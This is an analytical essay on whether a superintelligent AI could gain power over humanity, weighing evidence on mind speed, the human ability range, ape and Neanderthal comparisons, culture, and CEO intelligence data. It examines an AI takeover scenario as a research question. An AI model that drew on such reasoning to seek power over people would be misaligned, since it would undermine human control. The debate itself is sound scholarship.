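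One fast mind can replace many slower ones fairly well. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person can do the work of a thousand people by doing their jobs in turn, provided it can keep track of them all. Adding more workers is a poorer substitute for speed, because it helps only when the work can be divided. If a tenth of a job consists of steps that each depend on the one before, a million workers will still need at least a tenth of the time that one worker would.

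Whether speed or numbers can replace quality is harder to answer, but in principle they can, because a person with enough paper and patience could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including a quality superintelligence. Suppose the program needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is within the range of estimates for imitating a human brain neuron by neuron. At one operation a second, a person would take about 32 million years to work through one second of its thought. Somebody would have to give her the program, but she wouldn't have to understand any of it.

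So in practice quality is a separate advantage. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that, for machines, giving more computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every serious domain, even chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly. But they think more copies of a system could be enough to run large organisations that are collectively much more capable. A very fast mind could also use its extra time to research better designs for minds, and gain quality that way.

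### How wide the human range is

The meaning of "far above the best humans" also depends on how much humans differ from one another. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a diagram from his lectures that places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long line, with the village idiot right next to Einstein. He argues that the two humans' brains have all the same parts and almost the same design, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

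If Yudkowsky's picture is right, and distance on it reflects how hard each level is to build, an AI that equals an average person should pass Einstein soon afterwards. AI Impacts studied how long machines took to cross the human range. Besides the chess study, its October 2020 series includes *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (a computer strategy game), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (a test of labelling photographs) and a study of English draughts.

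| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years (2012–2015) |

AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level, at least in the four games. ImageNet is the exception, but its human figures are rough. The untrained level, 81% of images right with five guesses at each, is the median of five people, some of them friends of the researchers. The trained level, about 95%, comes from one annotator who had practised.

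Years are also an imperfect measure of distance, because the time needed to cover it depends on how much money and computing power people put in. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a range of ability that took chess programmers half a century to cross could take far less time, even though it is just as wide.

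AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study which found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It also cites one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. AI Impacts concedes that practice and character may explain part of these differences. Its best reply to Yudkowsky is that similar brains could perform very differently, as similar bodies do. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies are nearly identical in design.

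The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Yudkowsky's line shows differences in brain design and AI Impacts' figures show differences in performance. The size of a performance gap also depends on the task. Mice can't play chess, so a chess scale can't show the distance between a mouse and a person, and it makes the distance between two people look enormous.

AI Impacts attributes some of the variation in human intelligence to harmful mutations, which appear in every generation and make some brains work less well than others. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) finds this explanation incomplete because, although mutations may account for why people differ, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the one between that person and Einstein. AI Impacts concludes only that human variation reveals little about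 how hard it is to make a human-level mind smarter, since breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but adding a random part shouldn't be expected to improve it.

A wide human range would give people more time to notice an AI crossing it, but it wouldn't show how much room there is above Einstein. Yudkowsky thinks there is a lot, because evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over the meat, and Einstein had to do physics with that kind of brain. He calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person could have 5,760 of them in a month of waking hours, far more than anyone does.

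### Headroom

How far anything could outperform humans varies enormously from task to task. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. Noughts and crosses leaves no room for improvement, because almost every child learns to force a draw and no intelligence can do better against a careful opponent. Chess leaves plenty. Pinball leaves very little room for better planning, because nobody can predict where the ball will go after a few bounces. A machine could beat a person only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most unpredictable parts of the table.

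Chess engines kept improving well beyond the best humans. The first engine to pass the best human rating, in 2006, had 2,902 points, and by 2020 the leading engine had 656 more. The Elo formula predicts that the newer engine would score about 0.98 points per game against the older one, which is as lopsided as its match with the best human would be. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit, though one must exist because chess is a finite game and perfect play is possible. Nobody knows what rating perfect play would earn. The limit is known in draughts, which researchers solved in 2007.

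Sometimes a test's maximum score limits how far above humans a machine can appear to be. Nobody can score more than 100% on ImageNet, so a machine could beat the best trained human, who had an error rate of 5.1%, by only about five points. A machine with perfect vision might get the same score as one that was just very careful.

Open-ended research has no maximum score. A mathematician who proves one theorem can try a harder one, and an engineer can nearly always look for a cheaper or lighter design. Physics must limit some of this, but it's hard to see why the limits would lie just above the ability of the best human scientists.

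The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI has less room to outperform humans in work with long-term goals. In AI Impacts' account of their argument, intelligence helps a lot over short periods because detailed prediction is possible, but over long periods everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that human leaders with narrow AI advisers could compete with a superintelligence.

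AI Impacts doubts this. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them are both difficult, and people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. A chief executive may also need charisma more than a few extra points on a cognitive test, which would explain the Swedish figures just as well. Barak and Edelman's argument gives a reason to expect a smaller gap in business strategy than in chess, but it doesn't show that the gap would be close to zero.

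### AI against human experts in late 2026

The best systems are now ahead of human experts at some kinds of research. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent AI-generated proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. They also cite a recent proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user take control of a computer.

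Some of these results are not firmly established. The same list includes "candidate" refutations of a well-known hypothesis in computer science, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in one batch. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. According to Genewein and colleagues, such achievements also come only at steep computing costs for now.

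An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a METR time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer, so the true figure could be 20 hours or considerably more. Even so, a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, which would be a poor record for an expert whose work other people depend on.

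Genewein and colleagues say that current models still have clear limitations in continual learning (picking up new skills from experience after training), in tasks that involve very large amounts of material, and in robust planning. Human research assistants learn a good deal about their job in their first month, even if they have no hope of proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

Such an uneven profile is hard to place on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that people can't sensibly talk of intelligence growing exponentially unless all levels of it can be ordered along one line. *superhuman isn't well specified* makes the more practical point that questions like "Is it human-level?" reduce many dimensions to a yes or no, and recommends asking narrower ones. The answer is clear for chess, but many of the abilities people care about are more like persuasion,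 and a remote worker needs soft skills that are hard to train and measure. In a struggle for power, persuasion and planning would probably matter more than proving theorems, and neither has a measure as good as chess's Elo rating.

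## The comparison with humans and other animals

People who expect a superintelligence to be powerful often compare its position with that of humans among the animals. Yudkowsky, for example, used the comparison in 2017 in a reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher. It is the most familiar support for premise 2, the claim that a wide margin in intelligence gives a wide margin in power. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

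- Humans are somewhat smarter than chimpanzees.
- Because of that, humans control the chimpanzees' future.
- An AI could be smarter than humans by at least as much.
- Such an AI would therefore control the future of humans.

Humans clearly have that control over chimpanzees. Whether wild chimpanzees survive depends largely on which forests people clear and whether they enforce the laws against hunting, and chimpanzees have no say in either. Hardly anyone set out to subdue them, and much of the harm is a side effect of farming, logging and mining. It is less clear how much smarter humans are, whether being smarter gave them control, and whether AI could gain the same control over humans.

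### Toddlers, apes and ravens

The best-known direct comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. None of them had seen the tests before. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and six were about other minds, such as working out what someone is trying to do. If humans just have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about as much on both kinds of task. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, the children should have led mainly on the social tasks, at least before they went to school.

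| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Comparing quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
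| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Grasping what someone tried to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. Much of the social lead comes from one task, in which an experimenter solves a problem and the participant only has to copy her. The social score averages three groups of tasks, and without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20.

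The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them, so these results don't show that adult humans reason about objects no better than chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues think children later surpass chimpanzees mainly by learning what others in their culture already know. But children's brains also keep maturing, and a test at one age can't separate the two causes.

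The children also did better on several tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the special human skill may be reasoning about anything hidden, including other people's thoughts. The psychologist Povinelli (2004) had already argued for a difference of that kind in *Of apes & men*. In one of his experiments, chimpanzees could beg for food from a person with a blindfold over her eyes or one with it over her mouth. Two-year-old children chose the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees did not. Later experiments have weakened his case. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look in advance towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is, which suggests that they keep track of false beliefs at some level.

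The same battery of tests hardly separates apes from monkeys or ravens. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tasks for beaks and tested eight hand-raised ravens, which performed much like adult apes on five of the six groups of tasks. Perhaps these animals are about equally clever, or perhaps the tests don't measure whatever distinguishes them. Either way, nobody could use the scores to predict which species would have power over which.

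### The chimpanzee that remembered numbers

Some critics of the analogy go further and claim that chimpanzees are better than humans at some kinds of thinking. Their usual example is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a test in which five numerals appeared on a touch screen for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. A random guess would be right once in 120 tries. Ayumu was right about 79% of the time even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eye to explore the screen. None of the nine university students tested came close to his accuracy at that speed.

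However, Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns trained two people, who then matched him (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, 2009). Cook and Wilson trained two students, who beat him substantially (*Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, 2010). Two people per study is a tiny sample, but it is enough to refute a claim that humans can't do something.

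Several arguments against the chimpanzee analogy still include the original claim, although it has been refuted. Collins repeated the claim in a 2012 post, which he withdraws in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*.

*On the working memory of humans and great apes*, a review by Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), concludes that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for humans. That would put an adult chimpanzee level with a child of four or five. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment that produced higher estimates. Chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. The size of the gap evidently depends a good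 deal on the test, but there is no good evidence that chimpanzees are ahead.

### Counting neurons

Brain anatomy gives another way to measure the gap. The whole-brain figures below come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, except those for macaques, which come from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. The figures for the cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language, come from *The elephant brain in numbers*, except those for humans, which come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

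| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 12–16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1–3 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the plausible range for the human brain at 61 to 99 billion neurons, which is between two and four times the chimpanzee's estimated total. In the cortex, humans have at most about twice as many neurons as chimpanzees. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons.

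Believers in the analogy see this as support, because it suggests that a modest change to an existing design was enough to put one species in charge of the planet. But the table also shows a bigger step, from macaques to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have over four times as many neurons, yet they never gained anything like our power over monkeys. Davis similarly objects that animal brains grew enormously before humans appeared, without a spectacular gain in power.

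Whales suggest that the relation between neuron count and power is even looser. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, reported that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its neocortex than a human. The high whale counts may be wrong. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports 3.2 billion cortical neurons in that species, where an earlier team had estimated 12.8 billion, and suggests that the older method sampled too little tissue. But if the pilot whale count is right, having more neocortical neurons than humans has not given pilot whales, which have no hands and live by hunting squid, anything like human power.

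### Reasoning or culture

Humans may be far smarter than chimpanzees, but the analogy works only if that difference is the reason for our power. One explanation of human dominance is that each of us reasons better, so we can plan a hunt or invent a trap that a chimpanzee could not. The other is that humans learn from one another so well that knowledge builds up over generations, giving people tools and ideas that none of them could have invented alone.

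In *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*, MacLean (2016) points out that no one invented calculus or satellite navigation from nothing, since both rest on thousands of years of small advances. He cites a thought experiment by Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, in which a child survives alone on a desert island until adulthood. They suggest that this adult's mental skills might differ only a little from those of other great apes. Nobody can run the experiment, and the few real children who grew up without human company are poor evidence because they had usually suffered severe neglect as well.

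The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the longest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). According to a commenter's summary on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, European explorers with perfectly good brains often died where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked the local knowledge and had no one to teach them. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex tools such as boats after their populations became too small to preserve the skill. Henrich also argues that culture changed our bodies. Cooked and ground food needs less digesting, so our ancestors could evolve smaller guts and bigger brains, which could support more culture.

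A toy calculation shows how a small difference in learning could produce a very large difference in knowledge. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the skills its parents had and invents *a* new ones. The number of skills then settles at

*K* = *a* / (1 − *r*).

If a species invents one new skill per generation and keeps half of what its parents knew, it ends up with 2 skills. An equally inventive species that keeps 90% ends up with 10, and one that keeps 99% ends up with 100. Real cultures are more complicated, but the formula fits the experiments rather well, since the children outdid the apes most at copying. According to *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, chimpanzees and orangutans have tool traditions that depend partly on social learning, but there is little evidence that they imitate or teach.

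Intelligence still played a part in human success. Learning from a teacher takes a lot of thinking, and MacLean argues that human culture depends on both the ability to work out what others have in mind and a wish to share goals with them, and that neither is enough alone. Chimpanzees, for example, use much of what they know about other minds to compete. Henrich's evidence counts against a solitary genius outwitting everybody by reasoning alone, but a mind that was unusually good at acquiring and passing on knowledge would fit his account.

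Today's language models start with a large share of human culture because developers train them on a vast amount of human writing. The commenter who summarizes Henrich doubts that even a very capable model would have achieved much in 1950, when there was no internet to train it on. An AI that has absorbed all our books has roughly the same *K* as we do, since we can read them too, though no one person has time to read more than a tiny fraction. To get far ahead of humanity as a whole, it would have to raise *a*, the rate of new discoveries.

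### Two hundred thousand years without a farm

Our species appeared about 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people lived without farms for around 95% of human history. Cities and writing came thousands of years after farming. Early humans' brains were about as large as ours, although their shape kept changing for some time. The writer David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that culture, rather than any rise in innate intelligence, allowed humans to overtake them.

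Chapman exaggerates. Long before farming, people had fire, throwing weapons and boats, and they had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, though researchers still debate how much the climate contributed. A hunter-gatherer band was already much more dangerous than a troop of chimpanzees. But it was far less powerful than a modern state, and better brains explain little or none of the difference between the band and the state.

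So human-level intelligence can exist for a very long time before it produces great power. Part of the delay probably had little to do with thinking. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and people in several separate parts of the world took up farming within the next few thousand years, which suggests that farming depended on a warmer and steadier climate. Populations also had to be large and dense enough to keep new skills from dying out.

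How long an AI would take depends on which of these delays would apply to it. At a million times human speed, as in MIRI's thought experiment, 200,000 years of thinking would take about ten weeks. However, early farmers spent most of their time waiting for plants to grow, and a mind a million times faster would still get only one or two wheat harvests a year. But an AI would not have to invent farming, writing or electricity. It would start in a world that already has factories and networks, although others own most of them. The slow start of our species is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI could gain power.

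### Chimpanzees don't rule the leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the analogy relies on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards and live alongside them, but they don't control the leopards' future, and leopards kill them fairly often. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area runs its ecosystem or stops being prey. Adding gorillas, elephants and whales to the list of animals that humans dominate doesn't provide independent cases, because humans are the dominant species in each one.

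Even humans haven't beaten every less intelligent species. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats, which benefit from living near us. Rats breed quickly, hide easily and need very little. A gap in intelligence seems to matter most against large animals that reproduce slowly and need a lot of land, a group that includes humans.

Another commenter on the post doubts that encounters between species are contests of intelligence. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals competing for food or mates often stop short of serious fighting. In their best-known model, each animal either fights for a prize worth *V* or backs down, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury of severity *C*. If *C* is greater than *V*, the proportion of animals that fight settles at *V*/*C*, so when *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, one animal in five fights. The model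 doesn't include intelligence. In the related game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a stupid driver who can't turn the wheel beats a clever one who can.

That works only if the weaker side can do the stronger side serious harm. Chimpanzees can't threaten a logging company into backing down, so their relation to humans doesn't look like a game of Chicken. Humans have nuclear weapons and control the electricity supply, so at first they would be much more dangerous to an AI than chimpanzees are to us.

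A defender of the analogy can accept the leopard example and say that intelligence has a threshold. Below it, animals can't accumulate knowledge, so what a cleverer animal learns is lost when it dies, and extra intelligence is of limited use. Above it, each discovery adds to a growing stock of knowledge, and extra intelligence remains useful. This would explain why chimpanzees gained so little from being cleverer than leopards and humans gained so much from being cleverer than chimpanzees. The post also suggests there may be a divide of this sort, but leaves open whether there is another between humans and AI. I think the evidence from animals alone can't settle that question, because knowing that humans crossed one threshold doesn't tell us how many there are.

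### The Neanderthals

The Neanderthals are the nearest thing to a second case, and the gap between them and us was much smaller. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, and their brains were at least as large as ours on average. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' main spread into Europe. If modern humans won because they were slightly smarter, a slight advantage in intelligence can be enough to replace a rival completely.

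Archaeologists used to attribute the Neanderthals' disappearance to inferior abilities, but many no longer do. Neanderthals hunted large animals, made glue from birch bark and used pigments. In 2014 Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the usual claims that Neanderthals were worse hunters, worse toolmakers or incapable of symbolic thought, and found that the archaeological record did not support this explanation. The older comparisons were flawed partly because they often compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived much later and had inherited more culture.

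Low numbers may explain much of the Neanderthals' extinction. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and in 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated such populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could have driven them extinct even if they had been as intelligent as modern humans and had never competed with them. The simulation shows that a difference in cognition wasn't necessary for the extinction, but it can't rule out that one contributed.

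Modern humans were living in what is now Israel around 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals occupied the region later, and modern humans took it over for good only after that. If the modern brain were decisive by itself, it is hard to see why modern humans took so long to prevail. They also did not simply wipe out the Neanderthals, since most people outside Africa still carry 1 or 2% Neanderthal DNA.

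Some biological evidence supports the other side. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues studied a gene called *TKTL1*, whose modern human version differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid in the protein. In laboratory tests, the modern version led to more of the cells that produce neurons in the developing cortex. Critics soon pointed out that some people alive today carry the older version. Even if the effect is real, it would not by itself show that a difference in neurons determined which group survived.

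A small cognitive advantage may explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals, but population size and chance could have produced the same result, so the case is weak evidence that a small advantage is enough. It is better evidence that contests between groups with similar minds can take thousands of years to settle and can depend on the size of each group.

### A step that can only happen once

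Another objection is that humans have a kind of advantage over chimpanzees that nobody could have over us. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls it a "zero-to-one difference". Humans have symbolic language, science, and technology that improves from one generation to the next, and chimpanzees have none of these. An AI could have better physics than ours, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some physics, just as biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. Humans crossed this divide mostly through culture, so Vinding also thinks it is misleading to expect a comparable leap from improving one machine's "brain".

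He concludes that we could understand a superintelligence much better than a chimpanzee understands us. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas we can, and we have several sciences of the mind. Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a computer built around a star. A physicist can already calculate how much computing it could do and how long its signals would take to reach another one.

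This seems right about general understanding, which gives little protection. Someone who learns how a chess engine works, and even reads its source code, will still lose to it. In a conflict with an AI, people would need to anticipate its particular moves, or at least limit what it could do, and knowing the physics of computation would help only modestly with either.

The division into zero and one is also less sharp than it sounds, because what later looks like a difference in kind can begin as a difference of degree. In Herrmann and colleagues' copying task, the chimpanzees succeeded 10% of the time, and wild chimpanzees do pass on some tool use. An observer two million years ago might have described our ancestors as apes that copied each other a bit more reliably than the rest, and not expected anything important to follow. In the toy model of culture, a population that keeps 99% of the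 previous generation's skills builds up a stock fifty times as large as one that keeps 50%, though both keep some.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a more general version of the objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Any ordinary computer is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can. Deutsch argues that people are similarly "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He thinks chimpanzees lack this ability, and that there is no higher kind of understanding that would put a machine above humans in the same way. A machine might be faster or have more memory, but in his view people can make up for both by using computers.

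It is doubtful that people are universal in this sense. A system can be universal over one range of things without covering everything. For example, a numeral system that can express every whole number may still be unable to express fractions. And if there were ideas that no human could grasp, it is not obvious how we would notice.

Even if Deutsch is right, universality doesn't determine how long an explanation takes to find. A home computer from 1985 and a modern data centre are both universal, but the data centre is far faster at breaking codes and forecasting the weather. In a conflict, an explanation found ten years late is useless.

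It doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose that a long piece of reasoning has 10,000 steps and a person gets each one wrong with a probability of one in a thousand. The chance of finishing without a mistake is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. A machine that makes one mistake per million steps would finish correctly 99% of the time. People can check their work, and they can share it out or write software to do it, which is how mathematicians and engineers manage long calculations. All of this takes extra time, though, and the machine can use software too.

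### Speed and copying

If no further difference in kind is possible beyond human intelligence, an AI's advantage would have to be one of degree, and commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggest where it might be large. Training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years, while a trained AI could be copied in seconds or minutes, and its knowledge could outlast it. A single system could also be an expert in every field, so a chemistry result wouldn't have to go unnoticed in medicine for decades.

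One writer imagines waking up for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of those days, he would probably be overwhelmed by what had changed, even though the others were only about thirty times faster and thought no better than he did. He adds that the comparison works only if fast AIs fill the world, since a single fast mind among slow humans would spend most of its time waiting for them.

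Vinding's account of how humans became powerful makes it especially important that AIs can be copied. If human power came from networks of brains that exchange what they know, then the right comparison for humanity is a large population of AIs that do the same, not the single improved machine he argues against. But copies that share skills would also tend to share blind spots, so a million copies that think alike might discover less than a thousand people who disagree.

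Another commenter, who thinks that humans and chimpanzees hardly differ in individual intelligence, says that an AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and those that do can differ only in speed. He asks how fast an AI could accumulate it. We can't estimate that from other animals, because no other species has accumulated knowledge at a rate close to ours.

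## What power depends on besides intelligence

Davis makes the most direct attack on premise 2, the claim that a wide margin in intelligence gives a wide margin in power. Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in February 2015 that Bostrom never claimed that power must always grow in step with intelligence, which would be trivially true if "intelligence" just meant a kind of power.

Who is right depends on the definition of intelligence. If it means a test score or brain size, Davis is right, and Bostrom would agree. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve test questions and not much else.

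Bensinger uses "intelligence" to mean power that doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength or the details of its surroundings. But an AI trying to dominate humanity would be acting in particular surroundings, where people already own the power stations and command the armies. Bensinger's definition leaves open how much of the AI's power there would come from thinking, and this is the part of premise 2 that needs evidence.

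Davis and Bensinger also disagree about speed. Davis writes that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a machine ten times slower can do the same things if its users wait ten times as long. Bensinger answers that saving time is the ability that worries Bostrom. Transistors already switch over a million times faster than neurons fire, which is one reason for the millionfold speed in MIRI's thought experiment. Bensinger's argument is stronger, because finishing first matters in a conflict. But he concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit an AI more than its thinking speed does.

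### Chief executives and politicians

People differ in both intelligence and power, so researchers can check how closely the two are correlated. Some of the best data come from Sweden, where military service used to be compulsory and nearly every man took the same tests at 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the scores of about 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them became chief executives, including 148 who ran companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion).

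The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and graded him on traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and each point equals about half a standard deviation.

| Group | Cognitive score | Noncognitive score | Height |
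|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 cm |
| Chief executives, small companies | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 cm |
| Chief executives, large companies | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 cm |
| Physicians | 7.49 | 6.37 | 181.0 cm |
| Engineers | 7.11 | 5.89 | 180.5 cm |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.13 | 180.7 cm |

The heads of large companies scored about two points, or one standard deviation (15 IQ points), above the average man on the cognitive test. The heads of small companies scored a little under half a standard deviation above him. The median large-company chief outscored 83% of men, so roughly one man in six was smarter than he was, at least at 18. About one large-company chief in twenty scored below the average man.

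These chief executives stood out more in noncognitive ability, where the median one outscored 92% of men. When Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive, the median large-company chief ranked above 95% of men. Yet about 18,000 men working in management had a better combination, over a hundred for every man who ran a large company. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top.

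The result for pay is similar. The heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as people in ordinary occupations, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the three traits. *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* (Hedrih, 2023) describes another analysis of Swedish conscription scores, in which ability and earnings were strongly related overall but not among the very highest earners.

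In 2017 Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found from Swedish test scores that elected politicians, too, were smarter on average than the people they represented. But as Barak and Edelman emphasize, doctors score even higher and don't run the country.

So among humans, intelligence helps people gain power but doesn't determine who gets it. Personality matters at least as much, and presumably so do connections, luck and wanting the job. These figures also show no sign that the rewards of intelligence rise faster towards the top of the human range.

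What this implies for an AI is much harder to say. One standard deviation is a small difference between people who think at about the same speed, live about as long and can each be in only one place at a time. Large-company chiefs were also 4.4 cm taller than the average man, and Adams and colleagues calculate that a centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points in the selection of chief executives. That estimate would not apply to heights far outside the human range, and the findings on intelligence may not extend that far either.

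The number of top jobs is also fixed. If every man in Sweden had scored two points higher, the sample would still have included only 148 heads of large companies, and thousands of very able men would still have missed out. This scarcity partly explains the weak link between ability and position. An AI that could do a whole company's work wouldn't need anyone to appoint it chief executive, but it would still need customers, suppliers and a bank account.

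### When more thinking stops helping

In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies this idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about how much good a very capable AI could do. He proposes that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and would gain little by hiring more pilots.

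Planes and pilots are complements: each is of little use without the other. With ten planes and ten pilots, an eleventh pilot adds no flights. Other inputs can partly replace each other. Suppose a company's output is proportional to the square root of the product of its thinking and its equipment. A hundred times as much thinking then gives ten times the output with the same equipment. Premise 2 would be fairly safe if intelligence could partly replace the other inputs to power in this way, but very doubtful if they were complements, like planes and pilots.

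Amodei expects different tasks to fall in different places between these two cases. An online simulator based on his essay, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, lists five things that he thinks limit what intelligence can do:

- Experiments take real time. Cells divide and concrete sets at their own pace.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex to predict or control well.
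- People may refuse to cooperate, or the law may require a human decision.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

These limits differ in how long they last. People can collect missing data or change a law, but they can't change the speed of light. Amodei expects the other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

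In *AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction between capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects. Their evidence is that technology made people far more powerful without improving their brains. An AI that became more capable would therefore become more powerful only if it also got the access, authority and equipment to use its capability.

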